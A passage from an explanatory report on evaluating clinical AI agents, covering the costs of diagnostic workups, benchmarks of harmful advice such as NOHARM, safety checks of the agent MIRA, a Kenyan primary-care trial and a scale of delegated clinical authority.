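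Changing the model would have achieved most of that gain more cheaply. GPT-4.1 answered 28.8% of the same questions correctly with 274 tokens each, and its score did not differ significantly from that of OpenManus. Each token may have cost more, but is unlikely to have cost a hundred times more. The same model scored only 1.4% on AgentClinic, so a hospital would need to make this comparison on its own task.

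Newer models can cost much more to run. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks published in October, reports average costs of $0.02 to $8.70 per attempt on its healthcare tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, cost $7.10 and was the most expensive model on the cost frontier, the set of models whose scores no cheaper model matches. At least one model must therefore have cost more without scoring higher.

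### How a benchmark prices a workup

The medical tests an agent orders can cost far more than the tokens it uses. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark was an early attempt to price these tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built it from 304 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then question a gatekeeper model that holds the case, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

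Every visit costs $300. Consecutive questions count as one visit, which ends when the agent orders a test. A language model translates each test order into the billing codes that American hospitals use, and the software looks up the prices for those codes in a 2023 list from a large US health system. It finds a code for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimates the price of the rest. An agent that asks six questions, orders a blood count and a CT scan, asks two more questions and then orders a biopsy would pay for two visits and three tests.

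Published cases don't contain the result of every test that a doctor might reasonably order. In early trials the gatekeeper answered such orders with "not available", so the agent could tell that it was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, including ones with real results and ones with invented results, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

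Nori and colleagues also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors who confer before each action. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much, while the fifth checks the panel's consistency. In one setting, the panel also sees a running total of costs and can cancel a test after learning its price.

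| Who worked the cases | Correct diagnoses | Cost of care per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 | 304 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 304 |

With o3, the panel mainly saved money. Without a budget, it was 3.3 points more accurate than o3 alone, not a significant gain, but its tests cost 40% less. In one case that Nori and colleagues describe, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Off-the-shelf o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong answer after spending $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, confirmed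 the answer with a toxicology test, and spent $795. The example is hand-picked but fits the overall figures. The panel's additional discussion used more computation but saved money on tests, a trade-off that a combined total would hide.

Accuracy becomes expensive above the budgeted setting. Removing the budget raises accuracy by two percentage points and adds $2,339 per case, or about $117,000 per additional correct diagnosis. Using several panels raises it by another 3.6 points and adds a further $2,449 per case, or about $68,000 per additional correct diagnosis. These gains represent about six and 11 patients, respectively, so both costs per diagnosis are very uncertain. Whether either gain is worth the money depends on what those patients had and whether treatment could help them.

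### What the comparison with physicians leaves out

The physicians also worked on only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases, and the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. On those 56, MAI-DxO without a budget scored 83.9% and cost $5,084 per case. When it ordered tests one at a time, as the physicians had, its accuracy stayed the same and its cost fell to $3,991, still about $1,000 more than the physicians spent. The claimed 20% saving relative to physicians comes from comparing the budgeted version's average cost over all 304 cases with the physicians' average over 56.

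Ordering one test at a time saves money but takes longer, because each test has to wait for the result of the one before. The benchmark does not measure this delay. The delay is reasonable for a patient with months of unexplained weight loss, but an emergency department would pay the extra $1,093 and order several tests together.

All 21 physicians were generalists, and the rules barred them from using search engines, medical references and language models so that they could not find the published answers. In practice they would have looked things up or referred many of these patients to a specialist. The 19.9% is therefore a poor measure of what a health system achieves with such cases. The cost figure is similarly limited because it leaves out the specialist's visit and tests that would have followed a wrong or missing diagnosis.

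The benchmark also includes no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint, which is perhaps its most serious gap as a measure of cost. An agent that investigates everyone thoroughly will look good when every patient has a rare disease, but in a general practice most of its tests would find nothing, and some would raise false alarms that lead to more tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. They also describe their prices as first-order approximations for the United States that omit items such as patients' travel and physicians' reporting time.

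The benchmark's cost figures also largely leave out clinicians' time. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, but a visit costs $300 whether a doctor or an agent asks the questions. The total doesn't fall when an agent spares a doctor the interview, or rise when a doctor has to check the agent's conclusion.

The figures in the table come from the 2025 preprint, and the models are now old. *Science* published the study in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the tool as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, whereas the figure in the preprint was four times as accurate. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the published version covers two sets of cases and again found lower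 estimated testing costs in simulation.

### Whether better diagnosis needs more tests

Nori and colleagues found that the more accurate off-the-shelf models they tested generally spent more. They suggest that weaker models save money at the expense of accuracy, by considering too few diagnoses and never ordering the tests that would settle the diagnosis. Later work shows that the link between accuracy and spending varies.

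Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built a similar environment from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, a much more ordinary problem. They priced tests at US Medicare rates for 2025–26 and showed the agent each price. On a sample of 400 visits, Qwen3.8-27B was both the most accurate and the cheapest of ten open-weight models when all ten worked from text alone. Its median cost was $105 per patient, against $326 to $425 for the other nine. It usually diagnosed the patient on the fourth step, while most of the others took six or more.

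The best of the ten models was right on only about half the visits. It may also have stopped ordering tests too soon. All ten models scored higher when Wu and colleagues gave them the full record at once, so the tests they had not ordered contained useful information. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B spent $374 and scored slightly lower overall, but it missed 24.5% of the time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks, compared with 30.2% for the cheaper, top-scoring model. The difference was eight patients among 139, which is too few to show that the additional tests made the agent safer, but enough reason not to choose a model on price and average score alone.

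Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou worked through 307 cases from the same sample. Their orders cost $613 per patient, against $105 for Qwen3.8-27B on those cases, and their diagnoses scored lower than the model's. Wu and colleagues attribute the cost to defensive medicine, the habit of testing widely to avoid blame. But the physicians were reading machine-translated records from an American hospital, so the result is better evidence of how hard a fair comparison is than of how much doctors spend. The sample is also limited to patients ill enough to be admitted.

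*MedAction* (2026) reports a third result, from 100 difficult cases. A 27-billion-parameter model with no special training for the task diagnosed 46% correctly at $841 per case. After training in multi-step diagnosis, the same model diagnosed 70% correctly at $1,011 per case, an extra cost of about $700 for each additional correct diagnosis. OpenAI's older o3-mini diagnosed 62% correctly at $1,162 per case, more than the 27-billion-parameter model cost before or after training.

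Together, these studies suggest that poor test selection accounts for much of the spending, at least until an agent chooses tests well. After that, additional tests can still help, but at a much higher cost per diagnosis, as with MAI-DxO. This conclusion rests on comparisons within each study because the dollar amounts are not comparable across studies.

### Why a dollar in one benchmark is not a dollar in another

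Researchers price tests in different ways. *GraphDx* (2026) uses a language model, instructed to act as a billing expert, to estimate the cost of each test. The example prices in its instructions are $50 for a complete blood count and $75 for a basic metabolic panel, which covers salts, sugar and kidney function. Wu and colleagues instead charge a flat $45 for each blood draw. Ordering both tests from a single draw would cost $125 at the first set of prices and $45 at the second.

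The rules for missing results also differ. When a test is not in the record, Nori and colleagues invent a result and charge for it, while Wu and colleagues return nothing but still charge. *EvoClinician* (2026) also returns nothing, applies a default fee to any test missing from its price table, and adds a basic charge for every turn. Under the last two schemes, an agent that sensibly orders different tests from the original doctors is charged for tests that return no result. Some agents add to the bill by ordering the same missing test repeatedly. When Hulu-Med-30A3, a medical model in Wu and colleagues' study, ran out of steps, it had used two thirds of them to reorder tests that were not in the record. Its bill therefore reflects both the gaps in an old record and its own repeated orders.

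A cost figure is most useful for ranking systems tested on the same cases, with the same prices and the same rule for missing results. A hospital that wants to predict its own spending has to use its own price list and count the orders again.

### Counting tests without pricing them

Ferber and colleagues compared the tests that MIRA ordered with those that the Boston hospital had run on the same patients in their first 24 hours, without using prices. The average patient had about 36 different blood values on file. MIRA ordered 51.1% of the recorded blood tests, against 28.3% for the four board-certified physicians and 34.6% for the group of mixed seniority. In the typical case, MIRA ordered seven more of the recorded tests than the board-certified physician.

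This percentage measures coverage only. An agent that ordered every test on the menu would score 100%, so coverage alone cannot reveal waste. Ferber and colleagues therefore also calculated a Tversky distance, which measures how far one set of items is from another and allows different penalties for extras and omissions. The formula is:

distance = 1 − shared ÷ (shared + α × extra + β × missed)

"Shared" is the number of tests in both the order and the hospital record, "extra" is the number only in the order, and "missed" is the number only in the record. A distance of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Ferber and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1, so an extra test counted twice as much as a missed one.

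In an invented example, the hospital ran ten tests. A doctor orders five of them and no others, while an agent orders nine of them plus five others.

| Weights | Doctor's distance | Agent's distance | Closer to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extras count double (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | Doctor |
| Equal weights (α = 1, β = 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | Agent |
| Omissions count double (α = 1, β = 2) | 0.67 | 0.44 | Agent |

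Neither of them changed any orders, but the choice of weights determines which of them scores higher. Doubling the penalty for extra tests makes sense when the concern is waste. For a patient who might have a blood clot in the lung, a missed test could be far worse than an unnecessary one, so the weights in the third row would be the better choice.

With the study's own weights, MIRA was closer to the hospital's choices than the board-certified physicians were for blood tests (a distance of 0.607 against 0.784) and scans (0.508 against 0.628). The difference for microbiology tests (0.640 against 0.677) was not significant. These weights penalise overuse heavily, so they do not favour an agent that simply orders everything.

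Putting the average coverage and average distance for blood tests into the formula suggests that MIRA and the board-certified physicians each ordered about five or six tests per patient that were not in the hospital record. MIRA's total would then be about 24, well below the hospital's 36. This estimate is rough because it uses averages instead of individual patients' data, but it supports Ferber and colleagues' view that MIRA was not ordering indiscriminately. For scans, the physicians covered more of the record than MIRA (61.5% against 55.3%) but were further from it overall, which implies that they requested more scans the hospital had not done.

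The cost of MIRA's additional blood tests depends on how the laboratory charges. At a flat rate per draw, seven more values from the same tube of blood cost nothing extra, but if each value is priced separately, they could raise the laboratory bill by almost half. Ferber and colleagues point out that such tests are cheap to add and that MIRA showed no systematic increase in expensive imaging. The physicians probably ordered fewer tests than they otherwise would have because the study's order form offered no ready-made panels.

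One weakness of this measure is that it treats the hospital's orders between 2008 and 2019 as correct, although hospital doctors often order standard panels without needing every value in them. A small distance shows that an agent behaves like that hospital, including any habit of testing too much.

### When computation stops being negligible

Nori and colleagues estimate that MAI-DxO's computation costs about $0.15 per case and call this negligible next to the cost of tests, which is clearly right for their cases. Even at the cheapest MAI-DxO setting, care costs $2,396 per case, about 16,000 times as much. If they had underestimated the cost of computation a hundredfold, it would still be less than 1% of the total. In these cases, saving tokens would not be worth the risk of one unnecessary scan.

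The argument weakens as the workup costs less and the computation costs more. An agent that cost as much per patient as Claude Opus 5.5 did per *DAYJOB* task, $7.10, would add almost 7% to Qwen3.8-27B's median testing bill of $105. Running each case five times to check whether the answers agree would raise the computation cost to $35.50, about a third of the testing bill. *DAYJOB*'s tasks are not diagnoses, so these figures only indicate scale.

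Many tasks, such as answering patients' messages or drafting referral letters, involve no tests. Computation is then the machine's only cost, and whether it matters depends on the volume of work. A health system that handles 100,000 messages a year would pay $15,000 at $0.15 each and $710,000 at $7.10 each.

A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines is limited more by capacity than by money. The OpenManus researchers ran Llama-4 on four H200s, which are high-end data-centre chips. Handling one case at a time, this setup would finish about 112 cases an hour with Llama-4 alone and 52 with the most elaborate agent. If 80 requests arrived in an hour, Llama-4 alone would keep up, but the agent would end the hour 28 cases behind, and the last patient in the queue would wait about another half hour. Real servers process several requests at once, which raises both limits, but a system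 that is adequate on average can still fall behind on a busy evening. Model size isn't a reliable guide to what such a hospital needs. In Wu and colleagues' test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters and takes up about four times as much memory at the same precision.

How much a delay matters depends on how urgent the case is. The most elaborate OpenManus agent took 69 seconds per case, or about seven and a half seconds per exchange with the simulated patient. That is tolerable in a chat and short compared with the wait for a blood result, but too long for a team that needs a drug dose during a cardiac arrest.

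Clinicians' time often costs more than the tokens. At an assumed $120 an hour, a doctor's three minutes reading an agent's report cost $6, which is 40 times the cost of MAI-DxO's computation. Paying for more computation can therefore reduce the total cost if it shortens the doctor's work. Spending an extra dollar per case on a clearer report that saves the doctor one minute would save the hospital a dollar overall. Spending that dollar on a longer report that takes another minute to read would add $3 to the cost of each case.

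## Measuring harm to patients

An accuracy score treats all wrong answers alike, and it doesn't measure what the agent does after reaching the right one. An agent that correctly diagnoses a kidney infection gets full marks even if it then prescribes an antibiotic that could kill the patient because she is allergic to it. The score can also be zero when nobody is hurt, as when an agent mistakes one harmless rash for another but recommends a cream that is the right treatment for both.

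The allergic patient's prescription is an error of commission, which means recommending or doing something inappropriate. An error of omission is failing to recommend or do something the patient needed. A safety measure has to count both kinds of error, because an agent that never recommends anything makes no errors of commission but leaves patients with meningitis untreated.

Omissions can begin with the questions an agent doesn't ask. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article led by staff of the company Atman Labs, describes a woman who tells a triage tool only that she has had a headache since yesterday. The pain reached its peak within seconds, which suggests bleeding around the brain, but the tool never asks how it started and assigns her to routine follow-up. The article also cites a test of 1,000 simulated headache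 consultations. Models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given the complete history, and in only 13.8% when given a fifth of it.

### How NOHARM grades advice

NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) in *First, do NOHARM*, is the most detailed attempt to measure both kinds of harm. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who answers from the patient's record without seeing the patient. The team chose 100 of 4,356 consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients.

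Eight language models then proposed sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 management options, about 42 per case. A typical option is a single order, such as a urine culture or a five-day course of a named antibiotic. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option on a scale from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

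| Rating | Experts' view of the option | What counts as an error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The patient should have it | Leaving it out (omission) | Severe at 9, moderate at 8, mild at 7 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The patient should not have it | Recommending it (commission) | Mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the extreme rating. If one of them disagreed, it drops to moderate.

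The tested model reads the case and writes its advice in prose. A grading program built on language models splits the advice into separate actions and looks for each one among the rated options. For a simple urinary infection, a good answer would include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Leaving out the antibiotic would be an omission, and adding an opioid for the pain would be a commission.

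### The first version and its three scores

The December 2025 version tested 31 models and gave each one three scores. Completeness measures how fully a model recommended the actions that the experts considered appropriate. Restraint works like precision, which is the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, so it falls when a model recommends things the patient doesn't need. Safety falls as harmful errors of either kind add up. A moderate error counts five times as much as a mild one and a severe error 25 times as much, with a limit on how much the errors in one case can lower the score.

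The team also reported the number needed to harm, which is the average number of cases a model handles for each case with a severe error. A higher number is better. For example, a model that makes severe errors in 20 of 100 cases has a number needed to harm of five.

The models made between 11.8 and 40.1 severe errors per 100 cases. A dummy model that only offered reassurance and recommended nothing made 29, so following the worst models' advice exactly would have been more dangerous than doing nothing. A single case can contain several errors, so 40.1 errors per 100 cases does not mean that 40 patients were endangered.

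Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint. A very restrained model makes only high-confidence recommendations, so it avoids unsuitable drugs but also leaves out the blood test that would have revealed a failing kidney. A model with very little restraint includes that test along with a dozen other orders, some of them harmful. A model between these extremes can include most of the important orders and few dangerous ones.

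An experiment with prompts supports this explanation. When the team instructed models to recommend more, GPT-5 became safer and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less safe, presumably because only GPT-5 had been too restrained. The number of recommendations did not predict how many harmful errors a model made, so which actions a model recommends matters more than how many. A hospital that tells its agent to keep answers brief may therefore unintentionally change how safe the agent is.

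### The 2026 version

In 2026 the team added ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Each variant changes a detail, such as the patient's past medical history, in a way that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. The main comparison covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering.

Severity-weighted precision and recall replaced the three earlier scores. Recall is the share of the needed actions that the model recommended. The weights are now 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. This weighting can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a case might have seven needed actions, including one whose omission would be severe, two moderate and four mild, for a total weight of 44. A model that recommends everything except the severe one has an ordinary recall of 86% but a weighted recall of 45%. A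 model that recommends only the severe one and one of the moderate ones has an ordinary recall of 29% but a weighted recall of 73%. The team combines precision and recall into an F1 score, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The number needed to harm was about 34 for the best system and four for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four search-based tools had the lowest error rates. Every system did worse on the variants than on the original cases, even though the right advice was the same.

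Doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. In the first version, the worst models did worse than reassurance, but the two results can't be compared because the versions use different scales. The dummy model of 2025 made 29 severe errors per 100 cases, which could affect at most 29% of cases. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous since then, so the scoring must have changed. The fall from 40.1 to 24.6 therefore doesn't show whether models have improved.

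Harm rates also depend on the prompt, so a rate published without its prompt is hard to interpret. In NOHARM, a prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the search-based tools worse, perhaps because the tools' makers had already tuned them. In an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a brief safety reminder lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6% to 10.1% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*).

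Training a model on medical text does not necessarily make it safer. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found that models with this additional training consistently made more overconfident assertions. The search-based tools in NOHARM probably did better for another reason, such as the references they consult or their instructions.

Some omissions depend on the topic of the question. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, grades the harm of what a model leaves out from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several emergencies, meaning no harm from omission. In one scenario about harm reduction, which is advice on making a risky behaviour less dangerous, it scored 4, while the five other models scored 1 or 2. Many of these scores come from a single response, so any one of them is weak evidence, but an average over all topics would hide such a gap.

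### Whether a second model makes advice safer

The first version of NOHARM also tested teams of models. One model drafted the advice, and the others were instructed to review it for harm and revise it. Teams of three scored 8.0 points higher on Safety than single models. Teams of different models did better than three copies of the same model, and the best team combined an open model, a proprietary one and a search-based tool.

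The 2026 version adds that teams improved on the best single model only when a strong model did the final review, and that a badly chosen team could do worse. Mixing models from different companies again helped more than having one company's models review themselves. Wu and colleagues, the NOHARM researchers, suggest that models from different companies make partly different mistakes, so one can catch what another misses.

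In the unsuccessful system that Bedi and colleagues assembled, each model depended on what the previous one passed on. NOHARM presents the whole case in one message, so a reviewer can notice that something is missing. An agent that has to collect its own facts is more like Bedi and colleagues' system, because a reviewer cannot supply the answer to a question the agent never asked. The 8.0 points may therefore overstate how much a second model would help such an agent.

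### How far to trust expert ratings of harm

NOHARM's raters agreed on 95.5% of the options they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but under a loose definition that counts any ratings within a three-point range as agreement. Three physicians who rate an option 7, 8 and 9 agree that the patient should have it, yet one thinks omitting it would do mild harm, another moderate and the third severe. NOHARM concedes that judgments of severe harm are noisy, so it classifies an error as severe only when the raters are unanimous. This makes the severe category more trustworthy but probably too small, since it excludes errors that two of three specialists considered severe.

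The grading program, by contrast, raises the error count because it is very strict. It often marks an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a specialist replying to a colleague might reasonably leave to that colleague. The team replies that the strictness affects all systems alike, and that the errors matter if doctors treat the advice as complete. The first point supports the ranking of the systems but not the error rates themselves. It is unclear how much a more lenient reading would reduce the 80% share of omissions.

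The grading program, which is built on Google's models, is easier to defend against two other objections, that it may favour other Google models and that its grades may be wrong. OpenAI's models still came out strongest when Claude or Gemini did the grading. On 1,410 actions that physicians had labelled by hand, the program's agreement with them was 0.804 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.784 among the physicians themselves.

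Doctors are commonly asked to judge whole answers, but rating separate actions prevents good prose from swaying them. A 2026 JMIR news article describes a comparison in which physicians ranked complete responses on several qualities, including the avoidance of harm. A researcher interviewed for the article objected that such rankings favour fluent, conversational models. NOHARM's raters avoided this problem by judging short standardised orders. The weakness of this method is that the options came from eight language models. The precision score counts only recommendations that match a listed option, so a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models produced would not lower the score.

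Physicians' ratings are also expensive, and each new case has to be rated separately. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing the physicians with a panel of language models that rate harm in seven dimensions. But its results show that the models' judgments of what counts as harm differ widely, so the verdict would depend on which models were chosen. For now, a hospital would do better to have specialists rate a few dozen of its own cases than to have a panel of models rate thousands.

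### MIRA's prescriptions

NOHARM tests advice. Ferber and colleagues checked what their agent MIRA actually entered in the simulated record. A board-certified physician, who did not know whether MIRA or a human doctor had made the decisions, reviewed MIRA's treatment of 56 patients for six kinds of danger:

- severe drug interactions
- doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function
- drugs to which the patient was allergic
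- drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm
- unsafe opioid prescriptions
- duplicate treatments

The physician found no dangerous prescription in the first five categories and three duplicates in the sixth. All three were clinically reasonable, such as two blood thinners that overlap while the patient switches from one to the other, but MIRA's instructions should have been clearer.

The reviewer could also choose "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted a prescription. This is a weaker finding than "safe", because a patient may have allergies that the record doesn't mention.

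A separate check, also of 56 patients, was less reassuring. Of 468 prescriptions, 457 (97.6%) had the right numerical dose and 453 (97%) had the right route, such as by mouth or into a vein. That leaves 11 wrong doses and 15 wrong routes. Ferber and colleagues did not report how dangerous these errors were. A pharmacy system would reject some of them automatically, but others might reach the patient. A patient with eight prescriptions has eight chances of an error, so a hospital should ask for the error rate per patient as well as per prescription.

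MIRA also had to record the drugs that patients already took at home. It captured 95.2% of them, and 99.6% of its entries were correct. As in NOHARM, omissions were more common than wrong additions. If the list omits a blood thinner, a surgeon could operate without knowing that the patient is at risk of severe bleeding.

### MIRA's admissions

In another experiment, a modified version of MIRA decided whether to admit patients or send them home. Ferber and colleagues created 80 cases, half with pneumonia and half with pulmonary embolism. The reference answers drew on two scores that doctors use to judge how sick such patients are. MIRA received the underlying measurements but not the scores.

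| Condition | Needed admission | MIRA admitted | Could go home | MIRA sent home | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 19 | 0.86 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |

MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission, but also nine of the 42 who did not. In an emergency department, admitting too many patients is better than sending home someone who needs to stay, but at this rate unnecessary admissions would soon fill a ward. An agent that admitted everybody would also have found every needed admission, so the result is meaningful only because MIRA correctly sent the other 33 patients home.

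A larger test shows the same trade-off in newer models. *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (Van Oyen, 2026) describes MedSafe-Dx, a test in which 20 models decide which of 900 simulated patients need prompt attention. The six highest-scoring models missed 1.9% to 2.5% of the serious cases and escalated 27% to 29% of the benign ones. The older GPT-5.2 missed a similar share of serious cases but escalated 40% of the benign ones, so newer models have reduced false alarms without missing more patients.

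GPT-6 Astra has a dangerous weakness that its average results don't show. It missed only 14 of 640 serious cases, but 11 of those 14 were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. That is 44% of the patients with that disease, compared with about 0.5% of all the others. Van Oyen runs Cortico, which built the benchmark and sells software that does similar triage. The benchmark also bases urgency on the disease rather than on clinicians' judgment, and some pancreatic cancers can arguably wait a few days. Even so, a hospital should check an agent's misses for each disease before relying on the total.

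### What an absence of events can prove

No severe drug interaction in 56 patients sounds like a strong result. To see how strong it is, suppose that MIRA's true rate of such events is *p*. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − *p*, and if patients are independent, the chance that all *n* of them escape is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a true rate of 1%, 56 patients in a row would escape 57% of the time, so the result is entirely compatible with one event in every hundred patients. The conventional upper limit is the value of *p* at which an event-free series would happen only 5% of the time:

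(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. For 56 patients the limit is 3 ÷ 56, or 5.4%, and the exact calculation gives 5.2%. In a department that treats 90 patients a day, a rate of 5% would mean four or five severe events daily. The same formula gives the number of patients needed to rule out a given rate. To show that fewer than one patient in 1,000 suffers an event, a study needs 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, patients with no events. If one event occurs, it needs about 4,700.

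A two-sided 95% interval uses about 3.7 instead of 3 because it leaves only 2.5% on each side. MIRA's simulated patient made no premature disclosures in 933 conversations, so the upper limit on the rate of such disclosures is 3.7/933, or about 0.4%.

The same reasoning applies to admissions. MIRA missed none of the 18 pneumonia patients who needed admission, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. For the 20 patients with pulmonary embolism, the upper limit is 14%. The experiment therefore can't rule out that MIRA would send home one in seven patients with a dangerous clot, a rate few hospitals would accept.

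The upper limits are higher still for two reasons. First, *n* should count only patients who could suffer the event. If 15 of the 56 patients had a known drug allergy, *n* for allergic mismatches would be 15, and finding none would give an upper limit of 18%. Second, the rule assumes that the reviewer notices every event. If a single physician catches 80% of them, the limit for 56 patients rises from 5.4% to 6.7%. A test should therefore include many patients with allergies, failing kidneys or long drug lists, and have at least two reviewers.

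### From harmful advice to harmed patients

All the results so far concern potential harm, meaning what could happen if somebody followed the advice or if the simulated orders were real. Potential harm differs from errors in live use, because a clinician may reject bad advice, and from patients' outcomes, because many errors do no damage. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether its proxy outcomes match real ones, so finding out requires following patients.

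Sivanathan and colleagues summarise a prospective study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, in which a language model's advice was actively harmful in 7.8% of encounters, most often because it recommended the wrong drug or left out an important diagnosis. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those encounters, or about 46 of every 1,000 encounters overall. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. Much of the advice may have been less harmful than the reviewers thought, or the follow-up may have missed some injuries. In either case, the rate of harmful advice was a poor guide to the rate of injury.

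The best evidence on outcomes comes from a randomised trial published in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026). The trial took place in 2025 in 16 facilities run by the Kenyan provider Penda Health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and raised alerts. The tool could not order or prescribe anything, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

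| Level | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in live use | Unsafe or inappropriate advice among 1,000 outputs with a high-severity alert | 4.2% (1.1% clearly unsafe) |
| Quality of decisions | Odds that experts found the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 times as high with the tool |
| Quality of decisions | Odds that experts found the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 times as high with the tool |
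| Patient outcomes | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

Better decisions did not lead to measurably better health. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool (102 failures, compared with 94 without it), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a good deal or not at all. Michigan Public (2026) reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead a reader who doesn't know the raw counts.

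The trial provides better evidence that the tool was not dangerous. Among all participants there were 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. With 4,693 patients analysed in the tool's group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.06% for the rate of serious harm caused by the tool. This limit is somewhat too low because patients who share a clinician are not independent, and because reviewers may not recognise a death that resulted from something the tool failed to mention. It also applies to a tool whose advice a clinician could ignore, so an agent that sends its own prescriptions would need a separate trial.

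*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* cites a patient who developed bromide poisoning after following dietary advice from ChatGPT and needed psychiatric admission. A case report shows that such harm is possible but can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many people received similar advice and were unharmed.

Measuring the rate of bad outcomes in primary care takes very large trials, because most patients recover whatever their clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are so rare in this setting that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That is more than 14 times as many as his team enrolled. A trial in sicker patients, such as those in emergency departments, could be smaller because more of them have bad outcomes, but any harm the agent caused would also be worse.

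## Grading how much authority the agent holds

Formal authority is the easier of the two parts of human control to assess, because an evaluator can determine most of it from the agent's permissions and the hospital's procedures. Measuring the other part, practical ability, requires experiments on whether reviewers catch errors.

### Five grades of authority

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale from A0, where the software only provides information, to A4, where it manages care and adapts as it goes. The table applies the scale to one task, renewing a patient's blood pressure tablets.

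| Grade | Renewing the tablets |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The software shows when the tablets will run out and which checks the guideline recommends |
| A1, advisory decision support | It suggests a 90-day renewal, and the doctor writes the prescription |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | It fills in the prescription and sends it once the doctor has approved it for this patient |
| A3, bounded delegated action | It sends the renewal itself if the drug and dose are unchanged and the patient reports no problems, and passes other requests to a doctor |
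| A4, adaptive autonomous management | It follows the patient's blood pressure for months, orders blood tests and changes the drug or dose |

From A2 upwards, the software prepares an order that can go straight to the pharmacy. At A1 the doctor still has to write the prescription, which forces at least a moment's thought, but at A2 the doctor can approve the order with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3 the agent acts without such approval. A doctor who signs 50 renewals at once without opening them has approved them as a batch rather than individually, so by this definition the agent is working at A3, even if the hospital has classed it as A2.

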